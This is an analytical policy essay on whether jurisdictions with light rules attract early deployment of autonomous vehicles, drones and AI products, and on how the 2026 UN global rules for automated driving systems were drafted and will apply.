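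In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. They argue that earlier methods hid this effect. Firms are often said to stay put because complying with environmental rules is a small share of their costs. Levinson and Taylor doubt that this explanation is enough, because some studies found stronger effects in industries that pollute less.

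Governments can also compete by enforcing a law less, without changing its text. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined how American states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years. As the theory predicts, states eased enforcement to match laxer rivals more readily than they tightened it to match stricter ones. This is the best evidence here for a race, and comparing statutes would not have revealed it.

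*The Race to the Middle* (2025) predicts instead that competing states will settle on mainstream rules. Companies prefer rules they already know, compatible rules are more useful to everyone, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke Congress into taking over.

Some AI activities meet the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions better than others. A company can move its test cars to Phoenix, but to serve people in San Francisco it has to operate there. The second condition is easier to meet, since some politicians have advertised how little they require.

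### Uber's test cars in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber started a self-driving pilot in San Francisco with 16 Volvos, with people in the front seats ready to take over. California had required a permit for such tests since 2014, but Uber didn't apply for one, arguing that its cars were more like Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no permit. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and that same week Uber sent them to Arizona by truck, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016).

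In August 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an order that allowed companies to test and operate self-driving cars. Its only condition specific to self-driving cars was that someone, inside or outside the car, should direct it if necessary. Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016) quotes Ducey welcoming Uber "with open arms and wide open roads". The state's transport department advertised that it required no special permits, according to Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*.

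Lighter rules clearly explain when Uber moved, but they explain less about why companies chose Arizona. Its warm, dry weather suits early self-driving systems. Uber had worked on mapping with the University of Arizona since 2015, and GM and Alphabet's self-driving company, now Waymo, were already testing in the state. Uber obtained permits in California in March 2017, so Arizona's lighter rules had saved it a few months. A year later, San Francisco was one of its five test locations.

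On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

1. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The automated driving system (ADS), which does all of the driving within set conditions, kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk.
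2. At 1.2 seconds, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for a second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the human operator take over.
3. At 0.2 seconds, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was designed to brake hard only when this would prevent a crash, so it didn't brake hard merely to soften one.
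4. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn to run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

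A permit like California's might not have saved her. California required companies to train operators, test in controlled conditions first and report crashes, but it didn't require a second operator. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

### How Arizona and Pennsylvania responded

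Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed a second order, partly so that Arizona could "remain competitive in today's economy", as Smart Cities Dive quoted him. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met federal standards, could stop safely if the system failed, and had registration and insurance. The state had no process for checking these declarations. Uber submitted no declaration, because its cars always carried an operator.

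After the crash, Uber immediately stopped testing in all its locations, and eight days later Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. The rules for other companies didn't change, and in November 2019 the NTSB noted that they could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had done. It urged the state to require applications that include a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review the applications.

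Arizona instead made its existing approach permanent. A 2021 law put much of the 2018 order into statute, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. It passed 59 to 0 in the lower house and 26 to 1 in the Senate (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2813*). In Abruzzo's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (2025), a state official still listed the regulatory environment among the state's attractions, alongside climate, infrastructure and proving grounds. Her plans, ten years after the first order, included possibly writing reporting requirements into law.

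The Tempe crash changed Pennsylvania's oversight of testing more than Arizona's. Uber had tested in Pittsburgh before the state had any guidance. The state's transport department published guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, a company testing above 25 mph needed either a second operator or extra training for a single one. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state did, because they valued the state's approval. When Uber resumed testing there in December 2018, it used two operators and drove no faster than 25 mph.

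### Where robotaxis run and who has to agree

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, now operate under very different kinds of permission.

| Place | Permission needed for a driverless service | Who checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| California | State permits for testing, for deployment and for charging passengers | Officials review each application |
| Nevada | A state permit with a limit on fleet size in the first year | Commissioners vote on each application |
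| Texas | A state authorisation, enforceable since 28 May 2026, which doesn't expire | The company declares that it complies |
| Arizona | A written statement to the state | The company declares that it complies |
| Beijing and Wuhan | City permits in stages, from tests with a person in the car to fares without one | City officials, at each stage |
| Abu Dhabi and Dubai | A licence from the emirate's transport authority | The authority, after trials |

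Light rules alone don't explain the order in which Waymo opened its driverless services. Arizona's light rules may have helped the Phoenix area come first, in October 2020. But Waymo started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023 and didn't open to the public in Austin until March 2025, even though Texas had barred its cities from making their own rules for self-driving cars in 2017 and required no state permit.

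Later plans don't favour the states with the lightest rules either. Uber's robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro was due to open in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027 (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). All three companies have their headquarters in the Bay Area, which probably influenced the order more than the permits did. *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego* (Herger, 2026) lists 12 areas where Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox was testing or about to test, including three in California and three in Texas.

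In August 2026 Nevada approved paid driverless services around Las Vegas by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months and the other two up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). All three need separate permission from the county to serve the airport. A state can therefore limit the number of cars while it is still learning whether they are safe. California's permit requirement hasn't kept companies away either. By January 2019, 62 companies had permits to test with an operator.

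A strict state can affect deployment in lax ones. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company paused its driverless cars in every state, including Texas and Arizona, which hadn't asked it to. This resembles a small-scale Brussels effect, though damage to Cruise's reputation would explain the wider pause equally well.

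Driverless trucks are a better example of light rules attracting deployment. In spring 2025 Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Texas offered a busy freight route, long straight motorways and little snow, but California didn't then allow driverless heavy trucks on its roads, so Aurora couldn't have run the service there that year whatever the demand. In *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, Chenoweth (2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits as more trucks go into service.

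### Texas adds a permit

Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods without a driver. The state motor vehicle department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes the process. Authorisation is free, and the company applies through an online form. On the form, it acknowledges that its vehicles must be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, stop safely if the system fails, and be registered and insured. The company must also have given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles.

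If a vehicle endangers the public, the department can restrict or cancel the authorisation, but only after several steps:

1. It notifies the company and gives it time to fix the problem.
2. If the company doesn't certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and ten more after the result to ask for a hearing before a separate state office.
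4. The hearing must take place within 60 days of the department's request for it. If it doesn't, the company gets its authorisation back automatically.

The department says it is unlikely to act on complaints unless the danger involves serious injury or death. This is much like the self-certification American carmakers use, and penalties take longer to impose than a regulator would want in an emergency.

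Texas's list closely resembles Arizona's. Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires a statement that also covers federal law, safe stopping, traffic law, registration and insurance. Both states also require a plan for how police should handle the vehicles, and Texas added the recording device. The similarity fits *The Race to the Middle*, because companies that operate in both states benefit from familiar wording. It doesn't show that Texas copied Arizona, since federal guidance from 2017 already included several of the same ideas.

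Texas legislators passed the new rules a year before the Waymo incidents that might seem to have prompted them. In March 2026, a Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way, and in April another drove into floodwater in San Antonio, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After the flood incident, Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles under the federal system, which covers cars in every state, even those with light rules of their own. Federal rules can also become lighter. In July 2026, federal regulators cleared the way for some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

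The new requirement doesn't seem to have driven companies away. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed emergency plans from 16 companies in February, three months before enforcement began. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late November the state's list included 1,107 of Tesla's two-seat robotaxis, called Cybercabs, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Companies add vehicles to the list themselves, so it is a better measure of how many are permitted than of how many are in use. Tesla also had another reason to start in Texas, since its headquarters and a large factory are in Austin.

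Public opinion may push Texas to tighten its rules further. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies.

### Chinese cities and the Gulf

Chinese cities compete for robotaxis but still supervise the companies that run them. Shenzhen's regulation on self-driving cars took effect in August 2022. The same month, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the internet company Baidu to charge for rides in cars with no staff on board. Wuhan also opened more than 3,000 kilometres of roads to testing and became the main base of Baidu's fleet. A company moves through stages, first with a safety operator in the driver's seat, then elsewhere in the car, and finally watching remotely.

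Light rules explain little of this. Cities wanted an industry, the national government supported it, and Baidu could buy cars cheaply. In the autumn of 2025 its service was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. The rules also tightened. In December 2023 the transport ministry set national guidelines requiring at least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Wuhan and Beijing then adopted their own regulations, which took effect in March and April 2025. The cities had driverless taxis before the ministry set the national minimum, so it could draw on their experience.

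In the Gulf, governments invite particular companies. Abu Dhabi's first paid service, run by the Chinese company WeRide with Uber, started in December 2024 with safety operators on board. The service dropped the operators in part of the city in November 2025, after WeRide obtained a permit for fully driverless operation. Dubai wants self-driving vehicles to make a quarter of all journeys by 2030, and its 2023 law requires a licence and makes the operator compensate accident victims. Wide modern roads, little rain and a rich government that wants the technology would attract companies under most rules.

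Inviting a company doesn't guarantee deployment. In 2021 Dubai agreed with Cruise, its first choice, on a service that would start in 2023 and grow to 4,000 cars by 2030, but Cruise collapsed after its accident in San Francisco and never opened it. Saudi Arabia began a pilot in Riyadh in 2025 with WeRide and Uber, the same partners as Abu Dhabi. The companies may have carried their operating practices from one country to the other, but this isn't evidence that Saudi Arabia copied Emirati law.

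### Delivery drones in Rwanda

Rwanda is the clearest case of a small, poor country that deployed a technology early and wrote rules around it. In October 2016 Zipline, an American company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in small drones that drop packages by parachute. American rules at the time generally required pilots to keep their drones in sight, so Zipline's flights would have needed special permission in the United States.

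Rwanda had issued its first drone regulations earlier that year, and in 2018 it replaced them with "performance-based" ones. The aviation authority considers the risk of each mission instead of prescribing equipment, and the operator shows how it will keep that risk low. The authority could write such rules because it had watched one operator fly real missions for over a year.

Permission was necessary but wouldn't have been enough on its own. It also helped that Rwanda's hills make road journeys slow, that the country has a central blood service, and that its government was a paying customer. The deployment also produced good evidence. Nisingizwe and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022 that drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated driving time, and that the number of blood units expiring unused fell by two-thirds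 within a year.

Other countries followed, though mostly by hiring the same company. Ghana's service opened in April 2019, and the World Economic Forum, which had advised Rwanda on its rules, published guidance for other governments based on those rules. The United States certified Zipline as an air carrier in 2022 and allowed it to fly beyond the sight of observers in September 2023, seven years after the first Rwandan flights. By then Zipline had made more than half a million deliveries, most of them in Africa. Rwanda's experience probably made the American regulators' decision easier, but they still carried out their own assessment.

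### An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies operate under lighter rules for a limited time. Under a 2024 law, a company can ask the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for an agreement that relaxes particular rules while the company tests a product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once.

In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The patient answers questions, and the system decides whether to renew, without a doctor approving each case. It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes injections, drugs for attention disorders, and painkillers that carry a risk of addiction. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

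Doctronic almost certainly chose Utah because of the special permission. Other states generally require a licensed person to prescribe, so it couldn't have offered the same service there, and Utah's demand for cheap renewals in rural areas with few doctors isn't unusual. Texas has since opened a similar scheme, which took effect in January 2026 and allows tests of up to 36 months. Its legislature passed the law before Utah's agreement with Doctronic, so Texas was copying the scheme rather than learning from this result.

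### AI products that reached the EU late

Strict rules can also keep products out. The best-known AI products that reached the EU late are in this table.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, US and UK | July 2023 | Discussions with privacy regulators |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023, US and UK | May 2024 | No detailed reason |
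| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, US | March 2025, with fewer features | A privacy regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024, US English | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open up to rivals |
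| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025, with the UK | No detailed reason |

Five of the six delays ended after about three to eighteen months. Meta kept the exclusion in its April 2025 licence for Llama 4, but the licence lets Europeans use products that other companies build on the models. The restriction therefore falls mainly on European developers.

The stated obstacles were privacy law and competition law, not any specific duty in the AI Act. Most of these releases came before any of the Act applied, and its duties for general-purpose models began later still. But privacy law can't be the whole reason, because Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and still received Bard and Claude at the start. The difference for Bard was that the Irish regulator, which supervises Google for the EU, said the company hadn't given it enough information.

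Apple's case is the best test of whether a company's stated reason for a delay is the real one. Apple said the Digital Markets Act might force it to weaken its products' security, and it held back its AI features in Europe on iPhones and iPads, which the Act covers. European users could run the same features from October 2024 on Macs, which the Act doesn't cover, and this fits Apple's explanation. But the European iPhone release coincided with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, so some of the delay may have come from translation. Companies that dislike a law also have a reason to blame it. In mainland China, the features were still unavailable on iPhones more than a year after the American release because Apple needed approval there.

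Companies can also avoid strict rules without withholding a product. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe how a company could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. It might add a person who nominally makes the decision, so that its product no longer counts as autonomous, or claim a research exemption. They cite the precedent of genetically modified crops. After Europe regulated these, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops outside the legal definition. Companies have a financial motive to avoid the Act, since one estimate the paper cites puts the cost of compliance as high as €400,000 for some systems, but the paper found little documented avoidance so far.

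These delays are short compared with the sixteen years or more that Brazilian and Indian car buyers waited for compulsory airbags, but they still affect which countries supply evidence. If Americans use an assistant for eighteen months before Europeans do, the first reports of harm will come from a country with no comprehensive AI law, and European regulators can read them before the product arrives.

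### Evidence for others, or a low floor?

Defenders of light rules argue that some country has to go first, because regulators can't learn from a technology that nobody uses. Tempe and Rwanda both support this. The Tempe crash showed what happens when a single distracted person supervises a faulty system, and Pennsylvania used the lesson, but the pedestrian who was killed had not agreed to the risk. Rwanda gave more cautious countries years of flights to examine. Late adopters can benefit from such evidence without taking the early risk themselves.

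Light rules alone don't produce evidence. Arizona collected very little, and the detailed account of the crash came from federal investigators who could examine the car's records. Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, so comparable figures exist even for states that require no reports. Reporting rules can also create bad incentives. The NTSB noted that California's requirement to report each time an operator or the system switches off automated driving may encourage companies to let a system continue when it should stop. In Rwanda, researchers could measure the effect of drone deliveries because hospitals kept records of their blood supplies whether or not a drone brought them.

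Critics fear that the first permissive rule becomes the minimum that everyone else has to argue against. Arizona is their best example, since a death and specific federal recommendations changed almost nothing for other companies. By the 2021 vote, Waymo was already carrying passengers there, and legislators had an industry to lose. Konisky and Woods's finding about enforcement also supports the critics' concern, as does Texas's ban on local rules, which prevents Austin and Houston from raising the standard for their own streets. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes many states as having no requirements for managing the risks of testing.

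But minimum standards have risen in most of the other cases. Texas introduced a permit, China set a national minimum, and Rwanda adopted a fuller set of rules, and companies did not leave any of them. The increases were usually modest, and companies that already complied had little reason to resist. A large increase, such as requiring independent testing before launch, would be harder to introduce once thousands of cars were on the road.

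The design of the first permission may matter more than how light it is. Utah's agreements expire, so the state must decide again based on what the test has shown, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to supply the data. Nevada limits fleet size for the first 12 months, which gives the state a natural date for a review. Texas's authorisation continues until the department can prove a danger, so the regulator bears the burden of proof each time. A government that wants to go first could choose Utah's lighter terms and still keep the power to tighten them later.

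## Did the countries that deployed driverless cars first write the global rules?

The countries that deployed driverless cars first helped write the global rules, but the regulatory method came largely from elsewhere. Companies first sold driverless rides on a large scale in the United States and China, and both governments took part in negotiating the rules that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted on 24 June 2026. Those rules centre on officials reviewing a manufacturer's evidence before it sells a car, which is closer to European practice than to the laws of Arizona or Texas.

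### Two versions of one text

WP.29 adopted the same technical content in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries outside that system, chiefly the United States, China and Canada, which can write it into their own law. WP.29 had seldom developed a UN Regulation and a GTR together before, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by Autocrypt, a company that sells vehicle security software.

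Both cover automated driving systems (ADS) at Level 3 and above on the car industry's scale. A Level 3 system drives by itself in set conditions, such as on a motorway, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system, the kind in robotaxis, doesn't need a person to take over within its set conditions. The new rules don't cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. Many older UN Regulations were written on the assumption that every car had a driver and a steering wheel, so WP.29 amended about 90 of them at the same session.

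### What a manufacturer has to do

An ADS must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and pose no unreasonable risk. To show that it does, a manufacturer goes through these steps, which Sidley and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describe from the draft:

1. It sets up a safety management system, which means assigning people and procedures to find and reduce risks from the design stage until the cars leave the road. Auditors check that these procedures work.
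2. It defines where and when the ADS may drive, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and light.
3. It tests the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It also has to show that its simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.
4. It writes a safety case, which sets out claims about the system's safety, the arguments for them and the evidence behind each argument.
5. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case and may run tests of its own.
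6. After release, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles, reports serious events to the authorities and corrects faults. Each vehicle carries a recorder that stores safety data from the ADS.

The 2018 crash in Tempe illustrates what a safety case is for. Uber hadn't designed its system to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. A safety case would have required Uber to argue, with test results, that the system could cope with any pedestrian it might reasonably meet. A competent reviewer would probably have asked about people who cross outside crosswalks. The new rules wouldn't have covered Uber's car, though, because it was a test vehicle with an operator.

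Older car safety rules usually set numerical limits, but the rules for automated driving systems set very few. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

One reason is that nobody can directly test whether an ADS meets the human benchmark before release. American roads have roughly r = 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If an ADS were exactly that safe, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A manufacturer would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its system was safer than average. A company seeking its first approval can't have driven that far, and a large software update would make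 its earlier miles weaker evidence. It has to use indirect evidence, such as simulations, minor crashes and near misses, and an official has to judge whether it is good enough.

### Eleven years of talks

The UN work started well before anyone could buy a driverless ride. WP.29 began a programme on automated driving in 2015 and created a working party on automated vehicles in 2018. Two expert groups then spent about five years working out what the systems must be able to do and how to validate them, with one group on each question. A single group took over and finished the text in a little over two years, holding more than 20 meetings, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

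| Year | At the UN | On the road and in national law |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | WP.29 begins its programme on automated driving | Arizona lets companies test and operate self-driving cars |
| 2018 | The working party on automated vehicles starts | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe |
| 2020 | WP.29 adopts its first Level 3 rule (June) | Waymo opens a driverless service around Phoenix (October) |
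| 2022 | Expert groups work on requirements and validation | Baidu charges for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing; the EU adopts approval rules for fully automated vehicles |
| 2024 | One group begins to write the text, around the start of the year | China issues a voluntary standard; Britain passes its Automated Vehicles Act |
| 2026 | The working party approves the drafts (January) and WP.29 adopts them (June) | China issues a mandatory standard (August) |

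The 2020 rule covered only systems that keep a car in its lane in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h (MLIT, *自動運行装置（レベル３）に係る国際基準が初めて成立しました*, 2020). Carmakers planned to sell these systems to private buyers, mainly in Europe and Japan. Waymo and Baidu instead built robotaxis for cities and ran them for years with no international rule that fitted them. Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver more than five and a half years before the vote.

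### Who led the drafting?

Governments give different answers. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) described the rules as Japanese-led in *日本が主導した世界初の自動運転システムの国際基準が合意* (2026). It noted that Japan had co-chaired the expert group with the United States, European members and others, and said Japan had proposed the benchmark of the competent and careful driver.

Xinhua reported that, according to China's industry ministry, China had led the drafting of the core contents of the global rules, supplied data from tests and real use, and submitted dozens of technical proposals. *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* (Wu, 2026) links this claim to the posts China held as vice-chair of the working party and co-chair of the earlier group on what the systems must do.

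European accounts tend not to name a leader. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists six markets that endorsed the rules: Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. François Guichard, a UN official and the working party's secretary, called China's part "significant and constructive" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). That is praise, but not a claim that China led, and he was answering questions from China's state news agency.

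These claims are compatible, because different countries held different posts at different stages. A month before the vote, delegates from most of these governments stressed their efforts to share ownership of the work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Credit also matters less here than it would for a national law, because the GTR needed consensus. Having to satisfy the United States, China, Japan and the EU at once may be another reason the GTR contains so few numbers.

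### Whose method is it?

China's contribution is the easiest to trace because its ministry has said what it supplied. American officials co-chaired groups and voted for the global rules, and their representative said in January 2026 that the United States was proud of the work. But the method in the rules doesn't come from either country's law. Arizona and Texas accept a company's declaration that its cars comply, while Chinese cities grant permission in stages.

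The approval part of the global rules follows the European model. In August 2022 the European Union adopted type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which authorities audit a manufacturer's safety management and assess its evidence before sale. UN expert groups were discussing similar methods at the time, so the EU and the UN probably influenced each other.

Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster. American self-driving companies later adopted the idea, though no law required it. Uber's self-driving unit published a framework for a safety case in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash. Aurora published its own in 2021, and Waymo followed in 2023. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turned policies that American developers had already written into something officials can check. In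 both cases, early deployers supplied much of the practice, and governments that were used to approving products decided how to check it.

Even the origin of the benchmark is uncertain. Japan says it proposed the competent and careful driver, but British law has long defined careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a "competent and careful driver".

Japan has far fewer robotaxis than the United States or China, but it held a chair and had a vote on both versions. Abu Dhabi had a fully driverless service by November 2025, but the United Arab Emirates belongs to neither agreement and had no vote. The text was nearly finished when that service started, so the case is weak evidence that early deployment doesn't bring influence. Still, regular attendance in Geneva seems to have mattered more than the number of driverless cars at home.

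### When and where the rules apply

The GTR became official with the vote. No. 185 takes longer to take effect but requires less of governments afterwards. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice for No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives governments six months to object. The Regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. That many objections are unlikely, since the main car markets support it.

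The UN rule will then apply to every party that hasn't opted out, apart from countries such as Australia that limited their commitments when they joined. This makes it a default for late adopters. Mongolia, for example, joined in 2026 without reservations, so it will have to recognise No. 185 approvals from other countries unless it writes to the UN to decline. It can still use traffic law to decide whether and where such cars may drive. The carmakers' world association has already asked governments to harmonise their rules on use as well.

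The EU will probably be the largest market to apply No. 185 early. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington, predicted that the EU would add it to its approval system soon after the vote, and that Japan and South Korea would follow. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) had recommended voting for it because common rules would bring economies of scale and help European carmakers export. The EU makes some UN Regulations compulsory and accepts others as alternatives to its own law, and its choice here will matter to carmakers that have already prepared for its 2022 rules.

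Britain will add its own requirements to the UN rules. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects those rules to supply much of the technical standard for approval, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires separate authorisation, operator licences and monitoring in use. A car approved in Germany under No. 185 could therefore meet Britain's technical requirements and still lack permission to drive itself on British roads.

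### China writes the text into law

China's industry ministry released a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 4 August 2026, six weeks after the vote. It replaces the voluntary 2024 standard and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). China could move quickly because it had drafted the standard alongside the GTR, and the standard was already in the approval process the day after the vote.

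The Chinese standard follows the GTR closely. Its benchmark is a "qualified and attentive human driver", as Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* translates it, and manufacturers must manage safety throughout a vehicle's life and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. But it is more specific in several places:

- It separates the duties for Level 3 from those for Level 4. Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).
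- It sets test scenarios based on Chinese traffic, and an outside body has to run confirmatory tests, as SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes. Under the GTR, confirmatory tests are optional for each country.
- It covers remote assistance, in which staff in a control room help a car that is stuck. The UN group was still sorting out its terms for this in October 2026.
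- Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to users in manuals, on websites and on screens inside the car.

A foreign carmaker with a No. 185 approval will be able to reuse much of its safety case in China, but it will still need Chinese approval, as it does for ordinary cars.

### The United States voted for rules it may not use

The American vote doesn't oblige NHTSA to adopt the GTR. If the agency decides it can't, it has to tell WP.29 why in writing. In March 2026, Sidley's lawyers thought the United States would almost certainly not write the GTR into its regulations.

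A US safety standard requiring cars to drive like a competent and careful human would face a substantial legal obstacle. Congress requires safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own car and know whether it complies, and no manufacturer can certify competent and careful driving that way. NHTSA could instead write a separate regulation requiring companies to keep or submit safety documents, as it does for crash reports.

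On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may gain chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be longer, so the final guidance is unlikely before No. 185 has been in force for half a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

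The text may still affect American cars through exports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the United States, told NHTSA that some manufacturers were already designing to UN requirements. It also wanted to help make it possible for the two groups of countries to recognise each other's results one day. A company that has written a safety case for Germany has little reason not to use it in Texas too. But American buyers would have no right to see it, and NHTSA would usually have to ask for it, for example in a safety investigation.

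### Can every authority judge a safety case?

The Alliance supported the GTR but objected that no government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text requires. The text doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough, how to measure a careful driver, or what qualifications a reviewer needs. The Alliance also considered the pre-sale review "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism", which the United States has neither the legal power nor the staff to run.

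The Alliance has an interest in the outcome, since its members prefer to certify their own cars. But AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, also thought the GTR needed more checks. It drew the opposite conclusion about what to do, asking for independent reviews of safety cases, public summaries of them, and an international database of incidents.

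Late adopters have the most at stake here. A crash test produces much the same result in any good laboratory, so a small country loses little by trusting another country's test. But two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, and a manufacturer may choose which one to approach. Switzerland raised a version of this problem in January 2026, when it asked whether the Regulation's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to countries that only receive other countries' approvals. The British representative replied that the requirements would apply only to the authority granting the approval.

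That spares a small regulator from hiring simulation experts, but it may also leave the regulator unable to tell a good approval from a poor one. Most parties to the 1958 Agreement are probably in this position, because only 23 authorities have uploaded approvals to the UN's shared database, according to GlobalAutoRegs. European authorities have given poor approvals before, when they approved Volkswagen diesel cars that cheated in emission tests. American researchers and regulators exposed the cheating in 2015.

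Supporters of the new rules can answer that governments are already building ways to keep authorities' decisions consistent. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the working party approved a guidance document in September 2026 on what evidence to expect and how to interpret the requirements, and that delegates revised it again for WP.29's November session. Under the UN's cybersecurity rule, No. 155, an authority has to share information in the database at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and other authorities can comment. A similar procedure for No. 185 would let a strong authority question a weak one, though its comments couldn't block an approval. Monitoring also gives importing countries evidence they can act on, and a pattern of crashes is much easier to judge than a safety case. Japan's ministry describes manufacturers reporting crashes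 and faults to the authorities of the countries concerned.

The reply is persuasive about the direction of change, but not yet about the current situation. In October 2026, before the Regulation was in force, Britain listed requirements in it that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the campaign group ETSC warned that one passage could be misread as requiring a car to hand over control whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready to drive. The EU proposed measurable criteria for the incidents that companies must report. Japan wanted to discuss systems in which a single AI model handles everything from detecting the road to steering, because investigators may be unable to work out why a car using one crashed.

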